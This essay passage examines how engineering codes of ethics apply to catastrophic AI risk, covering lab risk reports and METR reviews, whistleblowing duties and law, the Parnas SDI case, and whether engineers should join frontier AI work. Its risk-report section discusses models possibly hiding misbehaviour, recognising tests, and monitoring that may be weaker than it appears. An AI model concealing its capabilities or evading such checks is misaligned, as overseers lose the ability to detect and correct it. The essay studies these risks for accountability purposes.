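It also matters who sets the limit, because a company can relax a limit it sets for itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the critic Nathan Calvin objected that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

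### How far the evidence goes now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close to a safety case for the company's most capable models as of mid-July. The section on misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, has eight main claims. The first is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", so they probably couldn't do serious harm without Anthropic noticing. Much of the rest of the section depends on this claim, because finding no misbehaviour would prove little if models could hide it. Anthropic listed ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale.

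The report expresses its conclusions in words. It describes hidden misalignment that affects nearly everything a model does as "very unlikely", and says Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it occurred. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. A reader can't tell whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and so can't compare it with HSE's limits. Words may be more honest than a number nobody can justify, but they make it hard to see when the company has exceeded its own limit. The commentary also highlights Anthropic's disclosure that one of its automatic filters for chemical and biological material had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed, which weakened any argument that relied on the filter during that time.

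METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on how it had trained the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than readers would suppose.

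METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process. METR's judgement is probably the best outside evidence on the question. It is mildly reassuring about the models of July 2026 but less so about more capable successors, because the reviewers were much less impressed by the evidence that didn't depend on the models' limited capability.

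A clean record isn't a full replacement either. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about that model in ordinary use. But Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning about Challenger. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, and Feynman wrote that the fact this hadn't caused a disaster was "no guarantee that it will not the next time", unless engineers completely understood the fault.

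METR also examined the risk that AI might speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time METR saw extensive private data. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk from a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the argument on trust. Some of Anthropic's own engineers can check it, and if they think the evidence doesn't support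 the published rating, hardly anyone else could notice.

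## When must a computing professional warn others?

The public depends on engineers inside AI companies to speak up when the evidence doesn't support a decision. All the codes require members to report dangers, but they differ on how much evidence a member needs and are vague about who should receive the report.

Suppose an engineer tests a partly trained model for its ability to help people make biological weapons. In 3 of 40 trials, the model gives correct advice on a step that novices usually fail. She recommends that the company pause training until experts have examined the answers. Her managers think the three answers were lucky guesses and decide to continue.

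### What each code requires her to report

| Code | What triggers the duty | Whom to tell | In what order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM Code (1.2, 2.5) | "Any signs of system risks that might result in harm" | Leaders, by implication; "appropriate parties" for major risks | Leaders first, then perhaps outsiders if leaders don't act |
| IEEE Code | "Factors that might endanger the public or the environment" | Not specified | Not specified, but "promptly" |
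| NSPE Code (II.1.a) | Someone overrules the engineer's judgement in circumstances that "endanger life or property" | The employer or client, and any other appropriate authority | Not specified |
| Software Engineering Code (1.04) | An actual or potential danger that the engineer "reasonably" believes comes from software | "Appropriate persons or authorities" | Not specified for dangers |

The ACM Code requires very little evidence before a professional must report a risk. Three bad answers are a sign of risk, so the engineer had to report them even if she doubted they meant much. The 1992 version, printed in Communications of the ACM, covered only dangers that might cause "serious personal or social damage". The duty is now broader, but ACM warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful". A false alarm could waste months of work and make colleagues less willing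 to listen next time. Before going further, she should repeat the test, ask a biologist to check the answers and listen to her managers' reasons.

If leaders do nothing to reduce the risk, "it may be necessary" to blow the whistle. This wording leaves the decision to the computing professional. Her managers might also continue training but add safeguards, which could be enough to mitigate the risk.

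Under the IEEE Code, her duty begins when she sees the results, whatever her managers decide. The word "promptly" leaves little room for months of further tests. Because the Code doesn't specify whom she must tell, her managers could argue that telling them was enough. That reading would make the duty nearly useless whenever a manager is the obstacle. It seems more reasonable to require her to tell someone with the power to deal with the danger, but not to keep going until she finds someone who agrees with her.

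The NSPE rule applies only once someone has overruled her. She recommended a pause and her managers refused, so it probably applies here, though it might not have if she had only filed the results. It is also firmer than ACM's rule, since engineers "shall" notify their employer and any other appropriate authority. Her managers could reply that a model nobody outside the company can use doesn't yet endanger life. That is a fair point while the model is secure, but the point weakens as release approaches or if someone could steal the model.

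An NSPE task force studied what happens when managers or regulators without engineering credentials overrule engineers. The task force suggested in its final report (NSPE, 2006) that the Challenger and Columbia shuttle disasters might have gone differently if engineers had explained the danger more clearly and assertively. It wanted engineers to learn to describe threats to life in plain terms and to understand the pressures that push a manager towards the wrong decision. "Three out of 40" may mean little to an executive, so the engineer should explain what a novice could do with those answers.

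The Software Engineering Code covers "potential" dangers, and her results probably justify a reasonable belief in one. She should also document significant issues of social concern and report them to her employer. The code sets an order of steps only for reporting violations of the code itself. Engineers should first speak to the people involved, and go to the authorities when that is clearly "impossible, counter-productive or dangerous". The same order makes sense for reporting dangers, because managers can usually fix a problem fastest. Another clause forbids managers from punishing anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project.

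### When the evidence is confidential

The test results belong to the company, and the engineer has probably signed an agreement to keep them secret. The Software Engineering Code protects confidential information only where secrecy is consistent with the public interest and the law. The IEEE Code has no clause on employers' secrets, but the engineer's contract would still apply.

Two rules in the NSPE Code partly conflict. One lets engineers reveal information without consent if the law or the code authorises it, and the duty to notify an appropriate authority presumably counts as authorisation. The other forbids them to disclose an employer's confidential technical processes without consent, and NSPE lists no exception to it. The 2006 task force resolved the conflict by holding that the duty to protect public safety outranks confidentiality and, "painfully", even the natural desire to keep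 one's job.

ACM's exception to confidentiality is narrower. Under Principle 1.7, members should protect confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the Code. Even then, they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities", and should first consider whether doing so is consistent with the Code. Under the looser 1992 version, the law or any other principle of the Code could release a member from confidentiality, so the duty to report dangers might have been enough by itself to justify disclosure.

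The engineer's results are evidence of a danger, which isn't necessarily a violation. Her managers' response may be better evidence of a violation. If the company's safety policy requires a pause after such a result, the managers broke an organisational rule by continuing. If they dismissed the result without checking it, they arguably failed to take the "extraordinary care" that Principle 2.5 requires. In either case, Principle 1.7 would let her show the relevant records to an appropriate authority.

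But suppose they repeated the test, consulted a biologist and honestly concluded that the risk was small. They could be wrong without having broken any rule, and Principle 1.7 would then give her no exception. Many disputes about catastrophic AI risk will probably be like this, because experts disagree widely about the odds. She could still argue that the public good comes first, as the preamble states. She could also invoke ACM's exception for breaking a rule on compelling ethical grounds, but she should first consider challenging the rule through existing channels.

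### Who are the appropriate authorities?

None of the codes defines an appropriate authority. An official can usually close a dangerous bridge or recall a dangerous medical device. An authority that handles warnings about dangerous AI abilities would need the power to intervene and the expertise to understand the test results. It would also have to keep those results secret, because the model's answers could help someone make a weapon.

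The company's board of directors is the closest candidate. It can overrule managers, and an engineer who goes to it keeps the information inside the company. But it shares the company's interest in releasing the model. Stephen Unger, a former chair of the IEEE's ethics committee, describes three engineers who tried this in about 1972 while working on BART, the San Francisco area's new rapid transit system. They had found unsafe practices that their managers ignored. The board rejected their concerns, and BART soon fired them. Later investigations confirmed their concerns.

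Professional societies are poor places to send a warning. ACM members should consider reporting violations of the Code to ACM, but ACM can act only against its members. IEEE asks for 7 to 10 business days to review reports made through its online reporting line, which "cannot address urgent or immediate safety issues". Independent evaluators such as METR have the expertise, but they can't order a company to stop.

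A government body responsible for public safety or national security seems the best fit, if it has people who can assess the evidence. Journalists and the public are not authorities in this sense, so ACM's exception wouldn't allow the engineer to post her results online. She could still argue publicly that AI companies test their models too little, as long as she didn't reveal anything confidential.

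### Truthful alarm and truthful reassurance

If she speaks publicly, she has to be accurate about how little she knows. With 3 successes in 40 independent trials, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20% (a 95% confidence interval). The trials also covered only one step in making a weapon. She could truthfully say that the model sometimes gives correct help with a difficult step and that the company continued training, but not that the model can guide a novice through the whole process.

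The same rules limit what a colleague can say in the company's defence. Under the NSPE Code, engineers must include "all relevant and pertinent information" in professional statements and must not omit a material fact. A colleague who announced that tests had found no sign of dangerous abilities would break this rule if he knew about the three answers. He could fairly say that the evidence was weak, but he would have to describe it. If he spoke at the company's request, he would also have to identify the company and disclose any interest in the matter, such as shares.

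ACM adds that members should not speak for an organisation without its permission, so the engineer should make clear that she is giving her own view. Members should also respectfully address inaccurate or misleading information about computing, so if the company publishes a false reassurance, she has some reason to correct it, within the limits of confidentiality.

The strictest rule is clause 6.07 of the Software Engineering Code. Engineers describing the characteristics of software they work on should avoid claims that are false or might reasonably seem "speculative" or "doubtful". Taken literally, this could rule out most warnings about catastrophe, because they concern things that haven't happened. It could also rule out confident promises that a future version will be safe. But the clause doesn't cover forecasts about AI in general, so engineers can still make them. They should label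 them as forecasts and explain what they are based on.

Engineers also have a practical reason for this care. *The Whistle-Blower's Dilemma* (Kumagai, 2004) quotes Unger's advice to engineers, "Don't exaggerate at all." Unger warned that an engineer can be 99% right and opponents will still use one small mistake to discredit the rest. He also advised checking every calculation and talking to people on the other side. Brian Martin, a researcher who had interviewed hundreds of whistleblowers, told Kumagai that people should not speak out until they had finished investigating and prepared an escape route. Waiting is sensible self-protection, but it conflicts with the duty in the IEEE code to disclose dangers promptly. An engineer could resolve this by reporting the danger internally at once and gathering more evidence before making a public accusation.

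### The Right to Warn letter and the law

The codes assume that a member who sees a danger is free to report it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how hard reporting was for AI employees in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

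In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that broad secrecy agreements kept them from raising concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report illegal activity, and many of the risks the signatories feared didn't involve breaking the law. ACM's Principle 1.7 has a similar weakness, though it also covers violations of the Code.

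California responded in 2025 with SB 53, a frontier AI safety law that also protects some whistleblowers. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects safety disclosures only if they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A biological weapon could easily exceed that, so the engineer's warning might qualify, but a warning about a smaller danger would not. She would also need to check whether the law covers her job. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

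In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect AI companies' staff if they report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. The same standard already protects federal employees, and courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe. AI companies' staff would need only a reasonable belief in the danger, and could report it inside or outside the company. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would give nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors.

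These were still proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues argued that they did not address some pressures on employees. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower protections. Federal law might weaken state protections as well as add to them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. The final wording would determine whether it affected SB 53's whistleblower rules.

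Even the Grassley bill would protect fewer warnings than the codes require. ACM members must report "any signs" of risk, but the bill covers "substantial and specific" dangers, and three odd answers might not amount to one. It is unclear whether present law would protect even a warning based on strong evidence. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body. They could not say whether the law would have protected that employee.

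Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues who are thinking of speaking up can tell who is right.

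Some employees have nevertheless gone public. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, presents as a difference from earlier resignations. (Whether an engineer should resign is a separate question from whether to give a warning.)

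By the codes' standards, Coxon was well placed to describe the companies' priorities because he had worked at both. His claim that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" is harder to defend, since he stated an uncertain forecast as a fact. But his warning seems to have had an effect. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan AI safety bill under negotiation in the Senate.

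### What societies have done for members who spoke up

The IEEE's support for members began with the BART engineers, who sued over their dismissal. In early 1975 the IEEE filed an amicus curiae brief, a legal argument from an outside party, in their case. According to Elden, the IEEE argued that an engineer's contract implicitly includes a duty to practise ethically, so an employer may not fire an engineer for fulfilling it. BART settled out of court, and the argument never became a binding precedent. The IEEE then formed a Member Conduct Committee, which could discipline members or recommend support for them. The committee soon backed Virginia Edgerton, whose employer had fired her after she raised problems with New York City's emergency-call system. She didn't get her job back, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Passionate Proponent of Professional Ethics for Engineers*.

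The committee's next major case involved Salvador Castro, an engineer at the medical-device company Air-Shields. (Elden dates it to about 1988, but Unger, who was involved, puts it in 1995 and 1996.) A colleague asked Castro to check a respirator for infants, and he found a misplaced valve that could expose a baby's lungs to dangerously high pressure. Several hundred of the respirators were in use. Unger writes in *Salvador Castro* that moving the valve would have fixed the problem easily. Castro told a manager, found months later that nobody had acted, and said he would report the fault to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company fired him shortly afterwards.

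Castro had told his managers first, as the ACM Code implies members should, but this gave the company time to get rid of him. Telling managers first is still sensible in most cases, but an engineer who expects retaliation has a reason to contact an outside authority sooner. The Software Engineering Code allows this when consultation would be dangerous or counterproductive.

The IEEE asked an experienced biomedical engineer to check Castro's claims, and he found them clearly valid. Its directors then authorised its lawyers to meet Castro's about a supporting brief, and by 2004 the IEEE had promised to file one if the case went to trial. The FDA forced a recall in December 1999, four years after Castro found the fault, but his lawsuit was still in court in 2021. He had turned down a settlement because he wanted a ruling that would protect other engineers in Pennsylvania, where employers could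 fire staff for almost any reason. Kumagai notes that federal law would have protected Castro if he had reported a polluted stream, but the FDA had no such protection for whistleblowers.

In August 1996, the IEEE also opened an experimental ethics hotline, where members could discuss a problem with an experienced colleague. It received one or two queries a week, including reports of faked test results and of a hospital software team planning to cut back on testing. Its volunteers sometimes told engineers that a case would be too hard to prove and that they should look for another job.

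A year later, the IEEE's executive committee closed the hotline for fear of lawsuits. Unger thought this fear was exaggerated. He had found that the American accountants' institute answered over 7,000 ethics calls a year and had never been sued over them. An IEEE task force got a quote of about $5,000 a year for $1 million of insurance and recommended reopening the hotline, but the executive committee refused. A planned fund for members in legal trouble also failed, because IEEE's lawyer worried about its tax status and others worried that asking the tax authorities would invite an investigation.

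In 2006, NSPE's task force considered similar help, suggested an ethics hotline, and concluded that engineers who try to behave ethically deserve more support than their society had given them. According to ETHW's *Professionalism and Ethics Interview of Walter Elden*, the IEEE resumed its ethics advice and support in 2022. An AI engineer who belongs to the IEEE may therefore get advice before deciding whom to warn, but she would still need a law to protect her job.

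## May an engineer help to build a system they think could be catastrophic?

An engineer who has reported a danger and failed to stop the work still has to decide whether to keep doing it. Other engineers have to decide before they take the job. Suppose an AI company offers one of them a job training its next large model. She thinks advanced AI has about a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone within a decade, and she knows the company will fill the post within weeks if she declines.

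### Permission to refuse and a duty to refuse

Principle 2.6 of the ACM Code is mostly about competence, but it also applies to her decision. Before taking on an assignment, computing professionals should evaluate whether they have the skills for the work and whether it is feasible and advisable. Their own ethical judgement "should be the final guide" in deciding whether to do it. Her manager may disagree and hire someone else, but she doesn't have to defer to the manager about whether the work is right.

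The principle clearly permits her to refuse, but it seems to require this only if she herself concludes that the work is wrong, since a guide is useless if ignored. A colleague who has thought just as carefully and reached the opposite conclusion may take the job.

Other rules are stricter, but they forbid particular acts rather than whole jobs. The Software Engineering Code forbids an engineer to approve software without a well-founded belief that it is safe. Under ACM's Principle 3.4, it is "ethically unacceptable" to design or implement processes that deliberately or negligently violate the Code's principles. She might work on a training team for years without facing either decision. The arguments from competence and time limits come closer to establishing a duty to refuse whole projects, but they depend on contested readings of the engineering codes.

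If engineers follow their own consciences, the most worried may refuse the work and leave it to less worried colleagues, which could make the team less careful. Most arguments for staying start from this concern.

### David Parnas and the Strategic Defense Initiative

The closest precedent is from 1985. Two years earlier, President Reagan had asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) or "Star Wars", aimed to destroy missiles in flight. In May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge invited David Parnas, a leading software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel of nine or ten scientists on the computing the programme would need. Parnas (1988) recalls in *SDI* that the pay was $1,000 a day.

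Parnas resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. In a traditional structure or circuit, small changes in the inputs cause small changes in the outputs, so engineers can test some cases and trust the ones in between. A large program has an enormous number of separate states, and a tiny change can make it behave quite differently. Nobody can test every state, and in 1985 proving a program correct mathematically was too cumbersome even for small systems.

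Programmers usually deal with this by testing a system in realistic conditions and repairing it in use. Parnas recalled seeing debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. Neither would work for SDI, because its first realistic test would be a nuclear attack, which would be over before anyone could fix a fault. The programmers also wouldn't know what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like, or which of their own sensors and weapons would still work. Parnas concluded that they would "never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". He repeated this to a congressional committee in December, as Gordon (1985) reported in *SCIENTIST ASSAILS 'STAR WARS' PLAN*.

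Parnas had worked on military software for years and did not object to defence work in general. He presented his refusal as a matter of professional duty. The subtitle of *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* ("Why I am not working on SDI") means "a view of professional responsibility" (Parnas, 1987). According to the introduction to an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he felt the public was being misled and did not want to take part in a fraud.

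Charles Seitz, a Caltech computer scientist who stayed on the panel, disagreed with Parnas. He told the Los Angeles Times (*Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*) that he was not convinced the system was "either feasible or infeasible". Other critics thought Parnas had decided too quickly, since the panel's purpose was to explore the problems and try to solve them. That argument supports doing the research, because nobody finds out whether something is possible by refusing to study it, but it gives little reason to rely on the result. Parnas had anticipated this reply, and several of his essays explain why he did not expect research in software engineering or artificial intelligence to solve the problems.

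Some scientists gave Parnas a worse reason. He said in the interview that they knew the system Reagan had described wasn't real, but told him "it is good for my laboratory". Old friends wrote to him that any way of getting more money for research was legitimate. Parnas thought they could say this without embarrassment because everyone around them took it for granted.

But he did not think refusal was always right. He would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, but he agreed with Einstein that refusing weapons work could sometimes "put the world in the hands of its worst enemies". He admitted that this seemed inconsistent.

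The precedent fits AI only in part. Parnas expected SDI to fail, whereas many AI researchers fear that their systems will become extremely capable and slip out of control. He was also a professor giving advice, so resigning didn't end his career, and to his surprise he didn't immediately lose his military contracts either. But his standard of proof applies well to AI. He refused because nobody could show that the system deserved the trust people would place in it, so he didn't have to show that SDI would cause a disaster or estimate the odds of one.

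### Developers who fear a catastrophe

The engineer with the job offer would have colleagues who share her fears. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did not "yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

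Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. Marks stays at Anthropic hoping that safety research there will make extinction less likely. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the world is "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, though he stresses that his concerns could prove moot.

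Coxon rejects the same explanation. In the resignation thread that Revkin (2026) reprints in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, Coxon writes that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe that "no one else will act responsibly". Coxon calls entering the final stage of this race a "hubristic gamble" and thinks that trying to solve alignment quickly would require extraordinary confidence that there was no better option.

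Coxon's evidence is less dramatic than the thread might suggest. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it harder to accuse him of talking up the company's value, though he still had equity in OpenAI.

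Other people left Anthropic in 2026 for different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, left in February. The resignation letter is in *Why I Left Anthropic*. In it, Sharma praised colleagues' integrity but described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Sharma also mentioned a series of crises besides AI and a wish to write poetry, so the letter is weak evidence about the danger of any particular system.

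Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent evaluator. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) describes the dilemma of the safety researchers who remain. They may take part in enormous harm if they continue, but less conscientious people may replace them if they stop. Benton thinks no single company is at fault, because competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety.

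### If someone less careful would build it anyway

The replacement argument is that refusing a dangerous job doesn't prevent the danger if someone else will do the work, and may increase it if the replacement is less careful. A company can make the same argument about its competitors. The argument works only if the work would go ahead at about the same speed without the careful engineer, and that engineer would make it safer.

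An invented example shows how a careful company can speed up a race enough to cancel the benefit of its care. Suppose there is a 60% chance that some company will build a dangerously capable system before anyone knows how to control it, and a 10% chance that such a system causes a catastrophe. The overall risk is 6%. A careful company then joins the race. It has an even chance of finishing first, and its system would be half as dangerous, so the average chance that such a system causes a catastrophe falls to 7.5%. But the extra competition raises the chance that someone builds the system too early from 60% to 80%. The overall risk is 80% of 7.5%, which is still 6%, so the company's participation has not made a catastrophe less likely.

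People who have worked at Anthropic disagree about whether the good it does outweighs its contribution to the AI race. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there, left in about August. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run and moving researchers to safety work, but thinks the company has significantly accelerated the race, partly by pressuring OpenAI and Google. Joe Carlsmith, who joined in November 2025, reached the opposite conclusion in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do good and expects that good to outweigh its contribution to the race, though he is less confident than he would like.

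Zarkesh also describes how the argument can distort judgement. Anthropic justifies building advanced AI partly by its distrust of the other companies, so it has an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. Coxon similarly told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. An engineer should be suspicious of an argument that depends on a low opinion of people she has never worked with, even though the distrust may be justified.

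None of the codes makes an exception for harm that someone else would have caused anyway. Luegenbiehl and Davis's case for a profession-wide duty is partly an answer to the argument that someone else would do the work, since an employer can't easily replace an engineer who objects if all other engineers follow the same rule. When staff at each company keep working because they expect other companies to build the system anyway, they make it more likely that someone will build it.

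A defender can reply that the rule isn't shared. Many AI developers belong to no professional society, and some work in countries where these codes have little influence. If only the most scrupulous engineers obey the rule, their rivals may welcome their departure. This is a serious reply, because the case for a common rule is much weaker when few people follow it.

The objection still defeats one version of the argument. If the engineer would do exactly what her replacement would do, her care makes no difference and can't be her reason for taking part. She needs to be able to name something she would do that the next candidate wouldn't, such as delaying a run after a bad test result. Nate Soares, a critic of Anthropic, makes a similar demand of the company's leaders in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He isn't sure whether it can be right to build superintelligence because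 one would do it more safely than a competitor, but he thinks anyone who takes this on has an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary.

An engineer's refusal can also affect what other people think. Coxon's resignation influenced lawmakers although, as Antonin points out, he was neither a chief executive nor a famous scientist. Few resignations will get that much attention, and later ones may get less. But the replacement argument is only about the work an engineer withdraws, not what other people learn from her decision.

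### Safety work inside the companies

A second defence is that someone has to make these systems safe, and that work is often best done at the organisations that have them. The codes partly support this. ACM expects members to identify and mitigate risks in machine learning, which is hard to do without access to the models.

Carlsmith gives an unusually full account of this defence. He puts the chance that companies like Anthropic destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, but he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. He argues that someone can do good inside an institution that does harm overall, so even if Anthropic were such an institution, that wouldn't settle whether he should work there. He also thinks companies are well placed to support restraint, for example by sharing credible evidence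 of danger. And if governments imposed a pause, somebody would have to use the time to learn how to make AI safe.

Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, which could lead to groupthink, and Carlsmith accepts that he is adding to the problem by working there. His presence might also suggest that he endorses everything the company does, so he published his disagreements with it. He and the company agreed in advance that he could write freely about AI, but that it would approve what he wrote about his own work there. If he can't write as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave, and he plans to arrange his finances so that he can afford to.

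This is close to what ACM's Principle 1.3 requires, which is that members be forthright about conflicts of interest and anything else that might undermine their independent judgement. But disclosing a bias doesn't remove it. Zarkesh had doubts about Anthropic while he worked there, but didn't appreciate the extent of his own "motivated reasoning" until he left.

The defence also depends on what the job is. Carlsmith works on how a model should behave, whereas the engineer in the example would help make a model more capable. She could answer that safety researchers need capable models to study. Marks writes that the plan, insofar as there is one, is for AI systems to become good enough at alignment to align their successors. Under that plan, almost any improvement in capability could count as contributing to safety, so nearly everyone at the company could use the defence. To rely on it, she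 should be able to explain which safety problem her work would help solve and why a less capable model wouldn't be enough.

Benton's move to METR shows that some safety work is possible outside the companies. Benton doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI development while they can't see what is happening at the frontier, and hopes to show that independent checks can work. An evaluator has fewer reasons than an employee to protect the company, but it also depends on the company for access. There is a good case for having people both inside the companies and at independent evaluators.

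### When the benefits seem to outweigh the risk

The engineer might also argue that advanced AI could save so many lives that the risk is worth taking. This defence is easier to make if they think the risk is small. The security experts Hall (2026) interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction* saw the recent incidents as a reason for tighter oversight rather than panic. A developer who shares that view and has evidence for it can reasonably decide under Principle 2.6 that the work is advisable.

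The argument that the benefits justify the risk is much harder to make when the chance of catastrophe is one in ten. Carlsmith does not believe that the benefits of advanced AI currently justify the existential risk of developing superintelligence, whichever company does it. Marks's explanation of why developers continue doesn't mention benefits. People inside the companies who openly give high odds of catastrophe tend to defend their work by pointing to the AI race or to safety research.

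The ACM Code lets her weigh such benefits against safety more freely than the NSPE Code does. But under ACM's Principle 2.1 she should resist inducements to neglect serious harm that might result from poor-quality work. A large holding of company shares is a strong inducement, and her argument about benefits to the world is less convincing if she would also become rich.

### Individual and collective responsibility

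Joseph Herkert, an engineering ethicist who helped to lead the IEEE's 2017 revision of its code, distinguishes between two levels of engineering ethics. Microethics covers individual engineers' decisions and their relations with colleagues, clients and employers. Macroethics covers the profession's collective responsibilities and society's decisions about technology. Herkert's 2009 chapter *Macroethics in engineering* uses climate change as the example.

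Climate change shows why individual duties aren't enough. An engineer who refuses to design a coal-fired power station hardly affects the world's temperature, and the client can hire someone else. But as a group, engineers help to write efficiency standards, train their successors and advise governments on what is technically possible. They can therefore share a responsibility that none of them could fulfil alone.

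The race to build advanced AI is similar, since each developer can truthfully say that stopping alone might change little. But climate change results from countless small contributions, whereas a single AI project might cause a catastrophe. An engineer on such a project would have far more individual responsibility than one who designs a single power station, and couldn't pass all of it to the profession.

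The codes mostly address individuals, but under ACM's Principle 1.1 professionals have a duty to benefit society "both individually and collectively". Under Principle 4.2, members should encourage all computing professionals to follow the Code, whether or not they belong to ACM. These principles don't cover how to organise a collective refusal, but they suggest that a member who only refuses to take part herself hasn't done everything she should under the Code.

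AI developers have started to act together. In July 2026, staff at several frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,100 signatures, and Nolan counted more than 1,300. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Marks, who writes that many developers "desperately want to slow down".

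A letter is much easier to agree on than a way to slow down. Benton notes that companies could currently face antitrust claims if they agreed to restrain themselves together. Zarkesh expects each company to prefer a measure of progress that suits its own position, and thinks any agreement would require some trust between rivals, even if outside evaluators checked it. Anthropic might find it especially difficult to trust its rivals, because it justifies racing partly by its distrust of them.

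These obstacles don't excuse an engineer who stays. If she took the job because she can't stop the race alone, she has accepted that only joint action could stop it. She should then support such action when she can, even if her company would lose its lead.

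## Do codes of ethics change what developers do?

A code that covers catastrophic AI risk can reduce that risk only if developers follow it. Researchers who tested whether the ACM Code influences developers' decisions found no effect. Studies of codes in other occupations have had mixed results, which suggest that codes influence behavior most where employers take them seriously and someone enforces them.

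### The 2018 experiment

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was built on the ACM Code, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work and, for each one, chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

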